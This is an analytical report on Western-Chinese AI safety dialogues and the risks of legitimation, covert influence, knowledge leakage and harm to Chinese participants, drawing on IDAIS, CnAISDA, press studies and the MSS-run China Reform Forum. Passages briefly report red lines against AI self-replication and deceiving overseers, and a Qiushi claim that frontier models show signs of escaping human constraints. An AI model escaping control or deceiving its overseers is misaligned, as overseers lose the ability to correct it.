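# Legitimation, influence and leakage risks in Western engagement with Chinese AI institutions

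## The exchanges and the four worries about them

Western engagement with Chinese AI institutions includes meetings, joint statements and research ties through which scientists, think tanks, companies and officials from the United States, Europe and elsewhere discuss the safety of advanced AI with people in China. American and Chinese companies build the world's most powerful models, so a safety agreement that left out either country would cover only some of those models. Critics object that the contact makes Chinese state policy look respectable, gives the Chinese Communist Party a way to influence Western opinion, or leaks useful knowledge. A fourth worry is that Chinese authorities may come to see the Chinese participants as too close to foreigners.

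### Who talks to whom

Diplomats classify such talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments. American and Chinese envoys held their first official bilateral dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Track 2 talks involve only private experts. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes a meeting, held at about the time of the Geneva talks, where American and Chinese specialists worked on testing standards for military AI. Track 1.5 talks mix officials with private experts. Singapore's April 2025 conference on AI safety research fits that description, though its hosts did not use the label. The Singaporean government convened it, and staff of several countries' AI safety institutes attended alongside researchers from companies and universities, including Tsinghua.

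The exchanges are only loosely "private", on the American side as well. The group in Thailand included Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who had been the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Its American members met Pentagon officials before they left and planned to do so again afterwards. One participant told DefenseScoop that good Track 2 dialogues connect to Track 1 through former officials who brief their old colleagues over a beer, and hoped that the Chinese side did the same. Information is supposed to reach both governments, so it is no sign that something has gone wrong when it does.

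The best-known series of exchanges between scientists is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit, developed the first meeting with Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who later founded the Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series. FAR.AI's account, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, lists meetings at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024 and in Venice in September 2024. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* adds a meeting in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before the World AI Conference (WAIC), a state-backed annual gathering, opened there. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence was the Chinese host in 2024. The Shanghai hosts were the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Qi Zhi Institute, which is led by Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner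 at Tsinghua who has been central to the series.

Each meeting ended in a joint statement. The Beijing statement proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. The Venice statement, published in Noema as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, also covered enforcement. It would require developers to demonstrate to their own national authorities that a system will not cross such lines, and it proposed an international body that could in time set standards and tie market access to compliance. The Shanghai statement dealt with misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend. The Venice requirements, at least, would apply to Chinese developers as much as to American ones. If these meetings flatter Beijing, that is probably due more to where they are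 held and who attends than to what the statements say.

Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise founded by Brian Tse, explains Chinese AI safety work to foreigners and foreign work to Chinese readers, and advises both. Its newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) gives a fair picture of who speaks on the subject in China. Two of the experts it quotes, Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao, work at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The former vice foreign minister Fu Ying was the founding head of CISS, which is the Brookings Institution's partner in a long-running dialogue. Tsinghua has a second institute, led by the policy scholar Xue Lan, for the international governance of AI. The article also quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai and includes an unsigned view from the China Institutes of Contemporary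 International Relations (CICIR), a foreign-policy think tank in Beijing. Their Western counterparts are mostly think-tank fellows and academics, such as Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who convenes Track 2 dialogues, according to the author note to Singer and Munga (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

All the Chinese bodies have ties to the state, but of different kinds. Foreign analysts have long described CICIR as an arm of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service. The Beijing Academy and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have had government backing since they opened. Tsinghua answers to the Ministry of Education, and China's Higher Education Law places the president of a public university under the leadership of its Party committee. Concordia AI is private, but the 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges every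 organisation and citizen to support state intelligence work. CnAISDA, launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, draws its members from institutions like these. Practically every possible Chinese partner has a Party committee, so the presence of one cannot distinguish a harmful exchange from a harmless one.

### Official talks since 2024

Government contact has been much thinner than contact among scientists:

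- November 2023: Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed, at their San Francisco summit, that their governments would talk about AI risk.
- May 2024: Envoys met in Geneva. Later that year the two sides agreed on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons, and then came a gap of two years from Geneva without another formal AI dialogue.
- 13–15 May 2026: President Donald Trump visited Beijing, and China's foreign ministry announced an agreement to set up an intergovernmental AI dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks.
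- 20 September 2026: Four months later Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. As Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported, Bessent said the United States had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.
- 26 September 2026: After a summit in Washington both governments announced an incident channel and a further session in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).
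- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as told in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The two governments describe these exchanges differently. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI, although the Geneva talks took place more than two years earlier. In China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua described the exchange as part of consultations on the economy and trade. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides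 had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. The Chinese foreign ministry, however, continued to write of a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

The talks still have little substance. On 10 November Bessent said that the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but China's public summary did not include this. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on the date of the November session, who would staff the channel or which incidents would count. AsiaOne's account of Shenzhen mentions the military understanding but no session of the dialogue. There is also an older reason to doubt hotlines. Lim and Kok recall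 that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. IDAIS, by contrast, met in Venice and Shanghai during the two-year gap.

The unofficial exchanges have fairly concrete aims. Shanahan describes them as a place for the frank discussion that governments cannot always have. In one exercise, the Track 2 group imagined that a weapon belonging to one invented country had killed a pilot from another because its algorithm failed. The players soon saw that nobody would believe this explanation unless both sides had shared safety standards and an agreed way of investigating accidents. The group has since worked on definitions, a voluntary code of conduct and guidelines for testing. Xiao Qian of CISS also fears that one side will mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. A participant told DefenseScoop that AI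 would probably not have reached the leaders' agenda in 2023 without Track 2 groundwork. The participant has an interest in saying so and the claim cannot be tested, but the timing fits, since the group took up AI around 2018. The benefits to weigh against the risks are therefore a lower chance that an accident turns into a crisis, and better-prepared official talks. IDAIS also seeks common limits on dangerous systems, but these are a more distant hope.

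### The united front, espionage and diplomacy

The united front is the Party's work of winning over or neutralising people and groups outside the Party, at home and abroad. In 1939 Mao Zedong called it one of the Party's three "magic weapons", along with armed struggle and Party building. The Central Committee's United Front Work Department coordinates it, and many other Party bodies, state bodies and friendship associations take part. The Party's regulation on the work lists intellectuals outside the Party and people who study or have studied abroad among its targets. Many Chinese AI scientists belong to at least one of these groups, so a Chinese guest at a dialogue may as easily be a target of united-front work as someone used to carry it out.

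Spies use covert means to get information that its owner would not willingly give. United-front workers, by contrast, want someone's support, or at least their silence, and can often seek it openly through invitations, honorary titles and dinners. If they hide anything, it tends to be who is behind the invitation. In diplomacy, declared representatives argue their government's case to another government, as He Lifeng did in New York. An association would be doing united-front work if it brought a famous foreign scientist to a conference so that a respected voice would praise Chinese AI policy.

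In practice, people blur these categories. One American in the Thailand group told DefenseScoop that someone at every meeting surely had the job of collecting information on the visitors. The American did not mind, because the group had come to get its views across and a report through Chinese intelligence channels would deliver them sooner. Such collection does no harm as long as the visitors say only what they meant to say. The categories are still worth separating because they require different remedies. Confidentiality rules may stop a leak but do not address flattery, and disclosing who paid for a trip does not protect a trade secret.

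### Four claims that evidence can test

Each worry is nearly impossible to refute when stated loosely, because someone can always say the damage is invisible. Each therefore needs to be stated specifically enough that evidence could show it to be false.

Legitimation, in its testable form, is the claim that respected foreigners, by attending or signing, make a Chinese institution, policy or government appear more rightful than it otherwise would. The claim has two parts. The first is that official speeches, ministry statements and state media present the foreigners' presence as approval. Anyone can check this against the published record, and it would be weakened if the record ignored foreign visitors or reported their criticism along with their praise. The second is that some audience thinks better of the policy as a result. Official texts cannot show this; it would take opinion surveys,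 or the stated reasons of governments that signed up to a Chinese initiative. Any effect also has to be measured against a baseline of presidential diplomacy. When Xi spoke at the White House in September of keeping AI under human control, Roytburg observed, the remark let Beijing present itself as the responsible party. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports the same contrast between the two presidents in Shenzhen. Three presidential meetings in a year confer a great deal of standing, so anyone who blames a scientists' workshop has to say what it adds, perhaps a technical credibility that politicians cannot supply.

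The worry about influence is that Party-directed organisations use the exchanges to change what Western participants say or advise, by means other than open argument. A researcher coming home from Beijing with new opinions does not prove this, because dialogue is meant to persuade. The Americans in the Thailand group are proud of having moved their Chinese counterparts from grand principles to the details of testing, and few people would call that an influence operation. Evidence for the claim would be an instruction or payment from a united-front body, concealed from the guests, followed by a change in their public position that served the Party and that the arguments alone did not explain. Historical cases are the best place to look, since archives, investigations and trials have sometimes exposed such arrangements years later. A single well-documented event, such as the April 2026 panel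 with Chinese experts in the US Senate, can show what the speakers said and whether the audience knew whom they worked for. Chinese participants departing from their government's line would be evidence against the claim. Failing to find evidence of influence would count less against it, because the claim is that the influence is concealed.

Leakage covers both capability diffusion, the spread of knowledge that helps others build more powerful AI systems, and unintended capabilities disclosure, which means accidentally revealing what one's own side's systems can do. Confirming either would require identifying information that the Chinese side lacked, that passed through an exchange, and that made a difference. Technical analysis can identify which topics carry such information. A conversation about how to run an incident hotline carries less of it than one about how to test a model for skill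 at cyberattacks. Publication data can show how much joint research takes place and on what, but not whether a given paper helped anyone. The comparison with other routes matters most. Lim and Kok report that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the output of someone else's. China called the accusation groundless. If the accusation is true, those firms got what they wanted without attending any dialogue, and a leak through an exchange would have to be large, or of a kind that distillation cannot supply, to add much to the risk.

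The danger to Chinese participants is the hardest of the four worries to observe. The worry is that contact with foreigners on AI safety makes a Chinese scientist more likely to lose permission to travel, face questioning, suffer in their career or stand trial. Evidence would include exit controls, which require people to get permission or hand over a passport before going abroad, and invitations that people accepted and then dropped. Ideally, researchers would compare these scientists with equally prominent colleagues who stayed at home. Court cases can establish that punishment happens, and surveys can establish that people fear it and change their behaviour, but neither yields a rate, and those with most to fear are the least likely to answer a survey. Public statements don't settle the question either. The experts in *China-US launch AI dialogue* wrote freely in favour of talks with Washington,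 but they did so in the week of a presidential visit, when the official *People's Daily* had just named AI safety as a challenge that the two countries share. This shows that experts can speak when the leadership approves of the subject, but it shows little about what happens to a scientist who keeps up the same contacts after that approval ends.

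## What the Chinese official record shows about legitimation

Legitimation happens in steps, and it can fail at any of them. A respected foreigner attends an event or signs a document, officials or journalists choose which parts to report, and readers take the news as a favourable judgement of the host. Readers' change of opinion then has to lead to something the host wants, such as a larger budget, another government's signature or more patience from citizens.

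The readers' step is probably the weakest, because a visit is evidence that a host is deserving only to the extent that the visitor is more likely to visit a deserving host than an undeserving one. If a scientist goes to every large AI conference, a careful reader learns almost nothing from seeing the scientist in Shanghai. Many readers are not that careful, or don't know how the scientist chooses. A signature should persuade readers more than attendance does, because it commits the signer to a text.

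It also matters who receives the credit. A safety institute gains when its superiors or foreign counterparts take it more seriously. A diplomatic programme, such as the Global AI Governance Initiative that China launched in October 2023, gains when other governments join it or use its language. The government as a whole gains when citizens or foreigners think better of Party rule. A visiting scientist may be glad to lend credit to an institute that tests models for dangerous abilities, but not to the Party.

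### Foreign experts in the Chinese press

The fullest record concerns credit to the government and does not cover AI. In *Praise from the International Community*, Fang (2022) searched coverage by 31 influential Chinese-language news outlets, from four years between 2010 and 2016, for foreign professors, researchers and commentators who spoke well of China or badly of its rivals. Fang found 2,076 quotations from 723 people in 67 countries. About 41 per cent of the people quoted were American, and economists were the largest group. The Columbia economist Joseph Stiglitz appeared 97 times, and in all 31 outlets. Party outlets carried an average of 67 quotations each and commercial outlets 45, perhaps because Party editors were more eager to follow the political line or because interviews with foreigners cost money.

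Some editors went beyond choosing whom to quote. Global Times presented a book by Francis Fukuyama as a case for "strong government", although the book treats state capacity, the rule of law and democratic accountability as the three pillars of a modern state. In February 2019 the *People's Daily* ran a glowing article under the name of Jenny Shipley, a former prime minister of New Zealand. She denied having written it; the paper had put it together from an interview two months earlier. Fang points out that refusing interviews offers little protection, since Chinese papers can take quotes from the Western press. A scientist who boycotts Shanghai may therefore still be quoted in a Chinese newspaper.

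Fang's data have two gaps that matter for AI. Fang removed critical quotations, so the figures cannot be used to compare how often Chinese outlets printed praise and criticism, although Fang says that criticism was much rarer. Fang also left out natural scientists and engineers, because the outlets mostly quoted them to explain technical points. AI safety researchers fall between the people Fang left out and those Fang included. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work helped to found modern AI, can explain how a neural network learns, but he also calls for global rules, a political opinion that an editor can use.

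The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a Canberra think tank, similarly found that the Party cultivates sympathetic foreigners with large social-media followings, and increasingly values them, because it thinks they build its legitimacy at home as well as help its propaganda abroad (ASPI, 2023). So there is good evidence that Chinese propagandists want foreign praise and know how to use it, but much less about how they treat visiting computer scientists.

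### An association made for foreign counterparts

With CnAISDA, the credit goes to an institution. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the main account of it, and draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. It describes a coalition with no new agency behind it. Tsinghua is at the centre and supplies the association's address and telephone number. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry are also members. In mid-2025 the association appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had begun with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. Several members test AI models, but the association itself does not seem to.

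Singer and colleagues conclude that the government's backing for the association "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". The association lets China take part in talks among safety institutes, outside the United Nations system that Beijing usually prefers, without imposing tests on Chinese developers. Because the association is a coalition, the government also does not have to pick a winner among rival institutions. Before the launch, groups in Beijing and Shanghai had both set up bodies that they hoped would become the national institute.

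The authors infer this motive largely from the association's design, and they hedge the inference. The network form by itself doesn't suggest that the association is for show, since Canada, France and India also built their institutes as networks of existing bodies. The language choices are stronger evidence. The website seems to exist only in English. The English name puts "safety" before "development" and the Chinese name reverses them, which the authors read as a possible sign that the founders were addressing two audiences.

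If CnAISDA exists to meet foreign counterparts, then gaining foreign recognition is nearly its whole function, and it achieves nothing if they refuse to meet it. A Western institute that holds a joint workshop with CnAISDA therefore adds to its credibility. Whether that is harmful depends on what CnAISDA's members do with their better standing at home.

For months, outsiders could not tell how close the association was to the state. Fu Ying had written that it had government support. At WAIC in July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at China's economic planning agency, became the first official to confirm this publicly. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* newsletter on the conference records his remark. A month earlier, Singer and colleagues had guessed that the planning agency might be the association's patron.

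### What China asked for in Geneva and offered in Shanghai

China's diplomatic aims are clearer. According to its official summary of the May 2024 talks in Geneva, the Chinese delegation wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for global AI rules. The delegation, led by the head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, also protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI, which include export controls on advanced chips. In its own summary, the United States instead stressed the misuse of AI, including by China.

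Chinese writers have kept to these aims since. The proposal that CnAISDA circulated at its launch in Paris put the United Nations at the centre of global governance, but also gave safety institutes an active role. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"). In it, 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026) complains that certain countries impose export controls unilaterally and form small clubs that bypass the United Nations. A foreigner who praises "global AI governance" in Shanghai may mean common limits on dangerous systems, but in official Chinese usage the phrase also includes an argument against chip controls.

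The scientists appeared at WAIC in July 2025, where Chinese officials also presented the programme. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference and proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, tentatively headquartered in Shanghai. The conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals, and ministers met representatives of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who leads the International AI Safety Report, gave keynote speeches at the main forum, where Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins joined a panel.

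Hinton, on what appears to have been a first visit to China, also had private meetings with officials. Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a Politburo member, received Hinton together with Andrew Yao, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie of Microsoft. According to the official account, Chen spoke of building a global governance framework together, and the guests agreed that progress must go along with safety. According to the account of a second meeting, with a vice minister of science and technology, Hinton warned that AI poses several safety risks and must stay under human control, then called it a promising field for cooperation. Neither account specifies the risks discussed. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised the loss of human control, the main subject of Hinton's public speeches at the conference.

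The officials who wrote these summaries kept what any government could accept and left out the particulars. They were using Hinton's presence as a guest, though only mildly. In the passages that Concordia AI reports, the summaries don't have him praising the Action Plan or the proposed organisation. They also don't establish whether official media suppress criticism, because Hinton was warning about AI everywhere, not attacking Chinese policy. Concordia AI had reasons to show the conference in a good light, since it had hosted a forum there and its chief executive signed that week's IDAIS statement. Its judgements are still fairly restrained. It noted that the Action Plan was issued under the conference's name, not the central government's, and that nobody had said which government bodies would carry it out.

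A year later, in July 2026, Xi Jinping himself gave the opening speech, and the World AI Cooperation Organization was established in Shanghai. Qing Yuan presents the organisation as China's answer to a call from the Global South and treats four points from Xi's speech as the basis for policy. The essay names no foreign scientist. Its outside authority is the World Bank, whose figures Qing Yuan uses to show that a few rich countries hold 87 per cent of large AI models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital. The absence of foreign scientists is only weak evidence, because a theory journal is unlikely to list conference guests. But it suggests that, once Xi had taken up the subject, the case for China's programme could rest on his authority and on developing countries' grievances, without help from Western laureates.

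### Two meanings of one word

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials also use it for political security. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, argued in 2025 that Western researchers had overlooked this when they welcomed signs of agreement on AI safety. One such sign was the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. The group's researcher Alex Colville compared these commitments with standards that China's internet regulator issued three months later, to take effect in November 2025.

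The standards list 31 main risks, headed by breaches of "core socialist values", which include undermining national unity and endangering national security. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. A body involved in the drafting helped to write a set of sample questions that treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed the commitments contributed to the standards. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Those from Zhipu and DeepSeek returned stock statements about the government's good work. Alibaba's suggested some programmes and added official messages.

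The chatbot test is very small, but the standards are solid evidence because a developer has to satisfy the regulator before it can legally launch a model in China. They show that one powerful agency counts censorship as part of "AI safety", but not that Chinese institutions are pretending when they use the term for catastrophic risks. At WAIC 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory released a framework, written with Concordia AI, that sets red lines for self-replication, help with biological weapons and deception of human overseers. Colville accepts that scientists are right to discuss catastrophic risks with China.

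Because of this double meaning, a visitor who praises China's "commitment to AI safety" gives officials a sentence they can print in defence of political filtering. A statement that names the danger, as the IDAIS red lines do, is much harder to use this way. Careful wording cannot stop an editor from inventing an article, as Jenny Shipley found, but it does make the distortion easier to expose.

### Foreign attention as help for safety advocates

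The best argument for engagement depends on the premise that foreign attention confers standing. Inside China, people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI compete for the leadership's attention with ministries and companies that want fast growth. An invitation abroad, a well-known co-signatory or a foreign counterpart can show their superiors that the subject is serious. On this view, the most important audience for a joint statement is a handful of officials in Beijing, and the statement raises the standing of people who want stricter rules.

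Singer and colleagues give much the same history. A small group of Chinese scientists began to worry in the late 2010s. In May 2023 some prominent Chinese figures signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and in November China joined the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. Singer and colleagues say taking part in such events "legitimized AI safety as a potential policy priority", though one that came second to growth. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese safety institute. The following month a major Party meeting set the goal of creating a supervision system for AI safety, and CnAISDA appeared in February 2025. The companies' December 2024 commitments were likewise a domestic version of promises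 that developers had made at a summit in Seoul that May, when only one Chinese firm signed them.

The order of events fits the argument but doesn't prove it. A committee advising China's science ministry had called for AI to remain under human control in 2021, two years before Bletchley, so the idea already had some official support. Singer convenes the kind of dialogues that this history makes look worthwhile. The authors acknowledge, however, that CnAISDA had not yet turned its foreign connections into domestic policy, particularly on rigorous testing of Chinese models.

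They also proposed a test in advance: whether top leaders at WAIC 2025 would engage seriously with the risks of the most advanced systems, and whether concrete commitments would follow. Judging by Concordia AI's account, the result was mixed. The advocates gained a platform but not yet any binding rules. Li Qiang said little on safety that was new since 2024, but one of the conference's flagship sessions, organised by CnAISDA, dealt explicitly with safety for the first time. The companies' voluntary commitments gained five signatories and a promise to join international dialogue, but lost their specific references to AI agents and robots. Zheng Nanning, an engineer who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that systems in charge of their own training could develop beyond human prediction and control.

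The *Qiushi* essay is later evidence, and in one respect better, because it appeared in a Chinese-language journal that guides Party officials on how to think about policy. An author who only wanted to impress foreigners would have chosen an English-language paper. In the essay, Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion, and that this could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026). Eleven days after the essay appeared online, the journal's website reissued its section on risks, including this passage, as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), "What real challenges does global AI governance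 face?"

Still, the warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Qing Yuan also recommends red lines, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but wants international cooperation to begin with less sensitive matters such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. The essay also promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization and attacks export controls. The concern about losing control and the pursuit of diplomatic advantage may both be real, since a government can fear a technology and also want to write the rules for it.

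The essay cannot establish where the concern came from. Foreign scientists may have contributed to it, but Chinese researchers had been publishing on these dangers for years, and by 2026 there were other influences. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that warnings from researchers at the American company Anthropic had drawn attention in China, where policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks. Officials can read such warnings without meeting foreign scientists. The argument for engagement therefore has good support for its premise that some of the official concern is real, but only suggestive support for its claim that exchanges strengthened that concern.

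### Whether foreign praise changes minds

The official record shows how the hosts intended to use their guests, but not whether they succeeded. Researchers have run several experiments on foreign opinion and support for the Chinese government, but none were about AI.

The closest study is McNamee and Liang's *How Useful is a Useful Idiot?*, which ran two survey experiments with about 4,800 people in mainland China and the United States. It appears to have been published in Comparative Political Studies as *Authoritarian Persuasion at Home and Abroad* (2026). Participants watched videos in which either American or Chinese speakers described how free and safe they felt in China and praised its political model. The researchers assigned the speakers at random, so any difference between the groups should come from who was talking. The American speakers were more effective than the Chinese speakers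 among American viewers, but not among Chinese viewers. The experiments compared one speaker with another, so they don't show whether the message itself persuaded Chinese viewers. A Nobel laureate talking about a technical subject might do better than the speakers in the videos.

This suggests that the people most open to a foreign advocate are the advocate's own compatriots, whereas critics tend to worry about Hinton's visit impressing the Chinese public. In a separate experiment, in which more than 8,500 Americans used a copy of TikTok, pro-China foreign influencers made viewers more favourable to China, while traditional Chinese state media made them less favourable. By this reasoning, what a scientist says about China after returning home deserves more scrutiny than a photograph in a Shanghai newspaper. However, the influencers were praising China, whereas most visiting safety researchers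 spend their time describing how AI could go wrong.

A second line of research suggests that Chinese citizens do care about foreign opinion in general. Huang's *How Information Bubble Drives the Chinese Public's Views of China's Global Standing* reports a March 2020 survey in which more than 83 per cent of respondents in China overestimated their country's popularity in North America and Western Europe. A randomly chosen group was then shown the real polling figures and rated China and its prospects lower than the other respondents did. A two-wave experiment in 2021 found the same pattern. The true figures moved beliefs about China's image by more than 20 percentage points and evaluations of China, its system and its prospects by five or six, and much of the effect remained two to four weeks later.

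The two findings are compatible. Years of stories about foreign admiration can raise people's general sense of how the world sees China, even if seeing one more American on screen makes no measurable difference. In Huang's figures, evaluations moved by about a quarter of a point for each point of change in belief. If a conference full of laureates raised the average citizen's estimate of foreign approval by a whole point, which would be remarkable for a single event, support would rise by roughly a quarter of a point. This estimate assumes that the ratio holds for small changes and for good news as well as bad. Nobody has tested either assumption, but a large effect on the Chinese public seems unlikely.

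Third countries are a different audience, and probably a more important one for China's governance programme. Researchers at Yale showed 6,276 people in 19 countries real messages in which the Chinese and American governments promoted their own systems, as one of the researchers described in The Diplomat (2024). Their published results show that the Chinese messages made people more favourable to China's model. Foreign publics can evidently change their minds, but the experiment tested only governments' own messages and did not measure what a Western scientist would add.

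Ordinary citizens do not decide whether a country joins a Chinese initiative, so the reasons governments give for joining the World AI Cooperation Organization would be a more direct test of legitimation. If ministers cite the eminent scientists they saw in Shanghai, the critics will have found the effect they fear. If ministers instead cite the computing power, training and cheap applications that Qing Yuan wants to provide to developing countries, the scientists' presence made little difference.

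## Historical cases of exchanges used for state influence

The best-documented Chinese case of covert influence through exchanges began in 1994. Few outsiders knew of it until 2022, when the Australian researcher Alex Joske published *Spies and Lies*, a book about the Ministry of State Security (MSS). Joske had started by studying the United Front Work Department, whose officials gave orders to sympathisers abroad but had little expertise in foreign politics and didn't seem to have the leverage to influence political elites. He came to believe that intelligence officers run most of the Chinese Communist Party's high-level influence operations, and that outsiders mistake these for the department's work.

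*China's Global Influence and Interference Activities* (Joske, 2023), testimony to a US congressional commission, traces the use of united-front work for intelligence to 1939, when Zhou Enlai, who ran the Party's intelligence work, advocated "nestling intelligence in the united front". Officers of the Ministry of State Security (MSS) have since posed as united-front officials, and the ministry runs several bodies that look like united-front associations but employ undercover officers. An MSS officer may therefore want goodwill as well as secrets. A Western host may be dealing with an intelligence service even if checks find no links between a Chinese partner and united-front bodies.

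### The China Reform Forum

The China Reform Forum presented itself as a reform-minded Beijing think tank close to the leadership. Joske told Kuo in the interview *Spies and Lies* that he had found that the MSS's Social Investigation Bureau had run the forum since its founding, using it as a platform for operations aimed mainly at the United States.

His evidence for this is circumstantial but extensive. He collected memoirs, old court cases and interviews with retired intelligence officers, identified a handful of people as undercover MSS officers, and followed them from one organisation to the next. He also used registration records. According to The National Interest's *How Spies Spread the Myth of China's Peaceful Rise*, two magazines and two front groups of the same bureau had once used the forum's address. The address alone proves little, since unrelated organisations often share a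 building. The overlap in people is better evidence, because several of the forum's leaders and scholars were officers.

Even reviewers who dispute Joske's conclusions accept this identification. Jensen, in *Book Review*, notes more than 60 pages of endnotes and adds that American intelligence agencies already knew of the ministry's role. But none of these reviewers repeated the tracing, so the identification still rests mostly on one researcher's work.

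The forum's officers attracted foreigners by posing as reformers who could introduce them to Party leaders and to other supposedly liberal thinkers. Foreign specialists on Chinese politics badly need conversations with people near the top, and few Chinese institutions could arrange them. The forum gained respectable American partners. It held annual conferences with RAND, a California research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, and RAND hosted the sixth in Santa Monica in August 2003. The Brookings Institution's *China's Peaceful Rise* (2005) advertises a talk in Washington by the forum's chairman, Zheng Bijian. These events were public, and the partners had no obvious reason to doubt that the forum was what it claimed to be.

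Some of the same officers also did ordinary espionage. In April 2001, Lin Di told an audience at the National Press Club in Washington that China was becoming more open and democratic. His listeners knew him as the secretary-general of a cultural exchange organisation. According to Joske, he was in fact the chief of the Social Investigation Bureau, and between public engagements he met secret agents, including a woman the FBI believed was its best source on China. Joske also told Kuo that officers behind the forum had tried to blackmail or corrupt some of the foreign scholars they met.

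WikiLeaks published cables from the American embassy, dozens of which quote what the officers said in private. Joske told Lee in *How China's state security controls its narrative in the West* that Ding Kuisong, the forum's vice chairman and a career MSS officer, assured American diplomats that gradual democratic reform was inevitable and that China would have to reckon with the Tiananmen massacre. Ding apparently kept his posts after the leak, which Joske takes as a sign that his superiors had approved of the performance.

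Ding's remarks were more cautious in one of the cables. The U.S. Embassy in Beijing's *Cablegate* (2009) records a meeting on 9 December 2009 between Ding, the economist Yu Yongding of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and William Burns, then an under secretary of state. Ding said the leadership was promoting "democracy within the Party" to control local officials, and that the press was increasingly free to report local corruption. Promoting democracy within the Party was official policy at the time, so nobody would have punished him for repeating it. The inference from his survival therefore depends on the bolder remarks in other cables.

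The two guests at the meeting sounded much alike. Both praised President Barack Obama's recent visit and doubted that China was yet America's equal. Yu, whom Joske's critics and interviewers do not connect with the MSS, was if anything more agreeable to an American listener, since he argued several times that China had to let its currency rise. Burns could not have identified Ding as an intelligence officer by listening to him. But Yu, a real scholar, offered much the same reassurance, which suggests that Ding's absence would have changed the message rather little.

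The Council on Foreign Relations' *Wikileaks, Zhongnanhai-ology, and the Prospect for Political Reform in China* questions some of the cables' reporting on Chinese elite politics because the diplomats drew on gossip websites. The cable on the Burns meeting does not have this problem, since an American took notes and Burns approved the text. It is reliable on what Ding said but contains nothing about his employer.

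### Whether the forum changed American policy

Joske thinks the forum's greatest success was the idea of China's "peaceful rise", the claim that China could become a great power without threatening anyone. Zheng, whom Joske describes as the forum's figurehead, introduced the phrase in November 2003. He had recently been executive vice president of the Central Party School, and Henry Kissinger praised his thesis as a "quasi-official policy statement".

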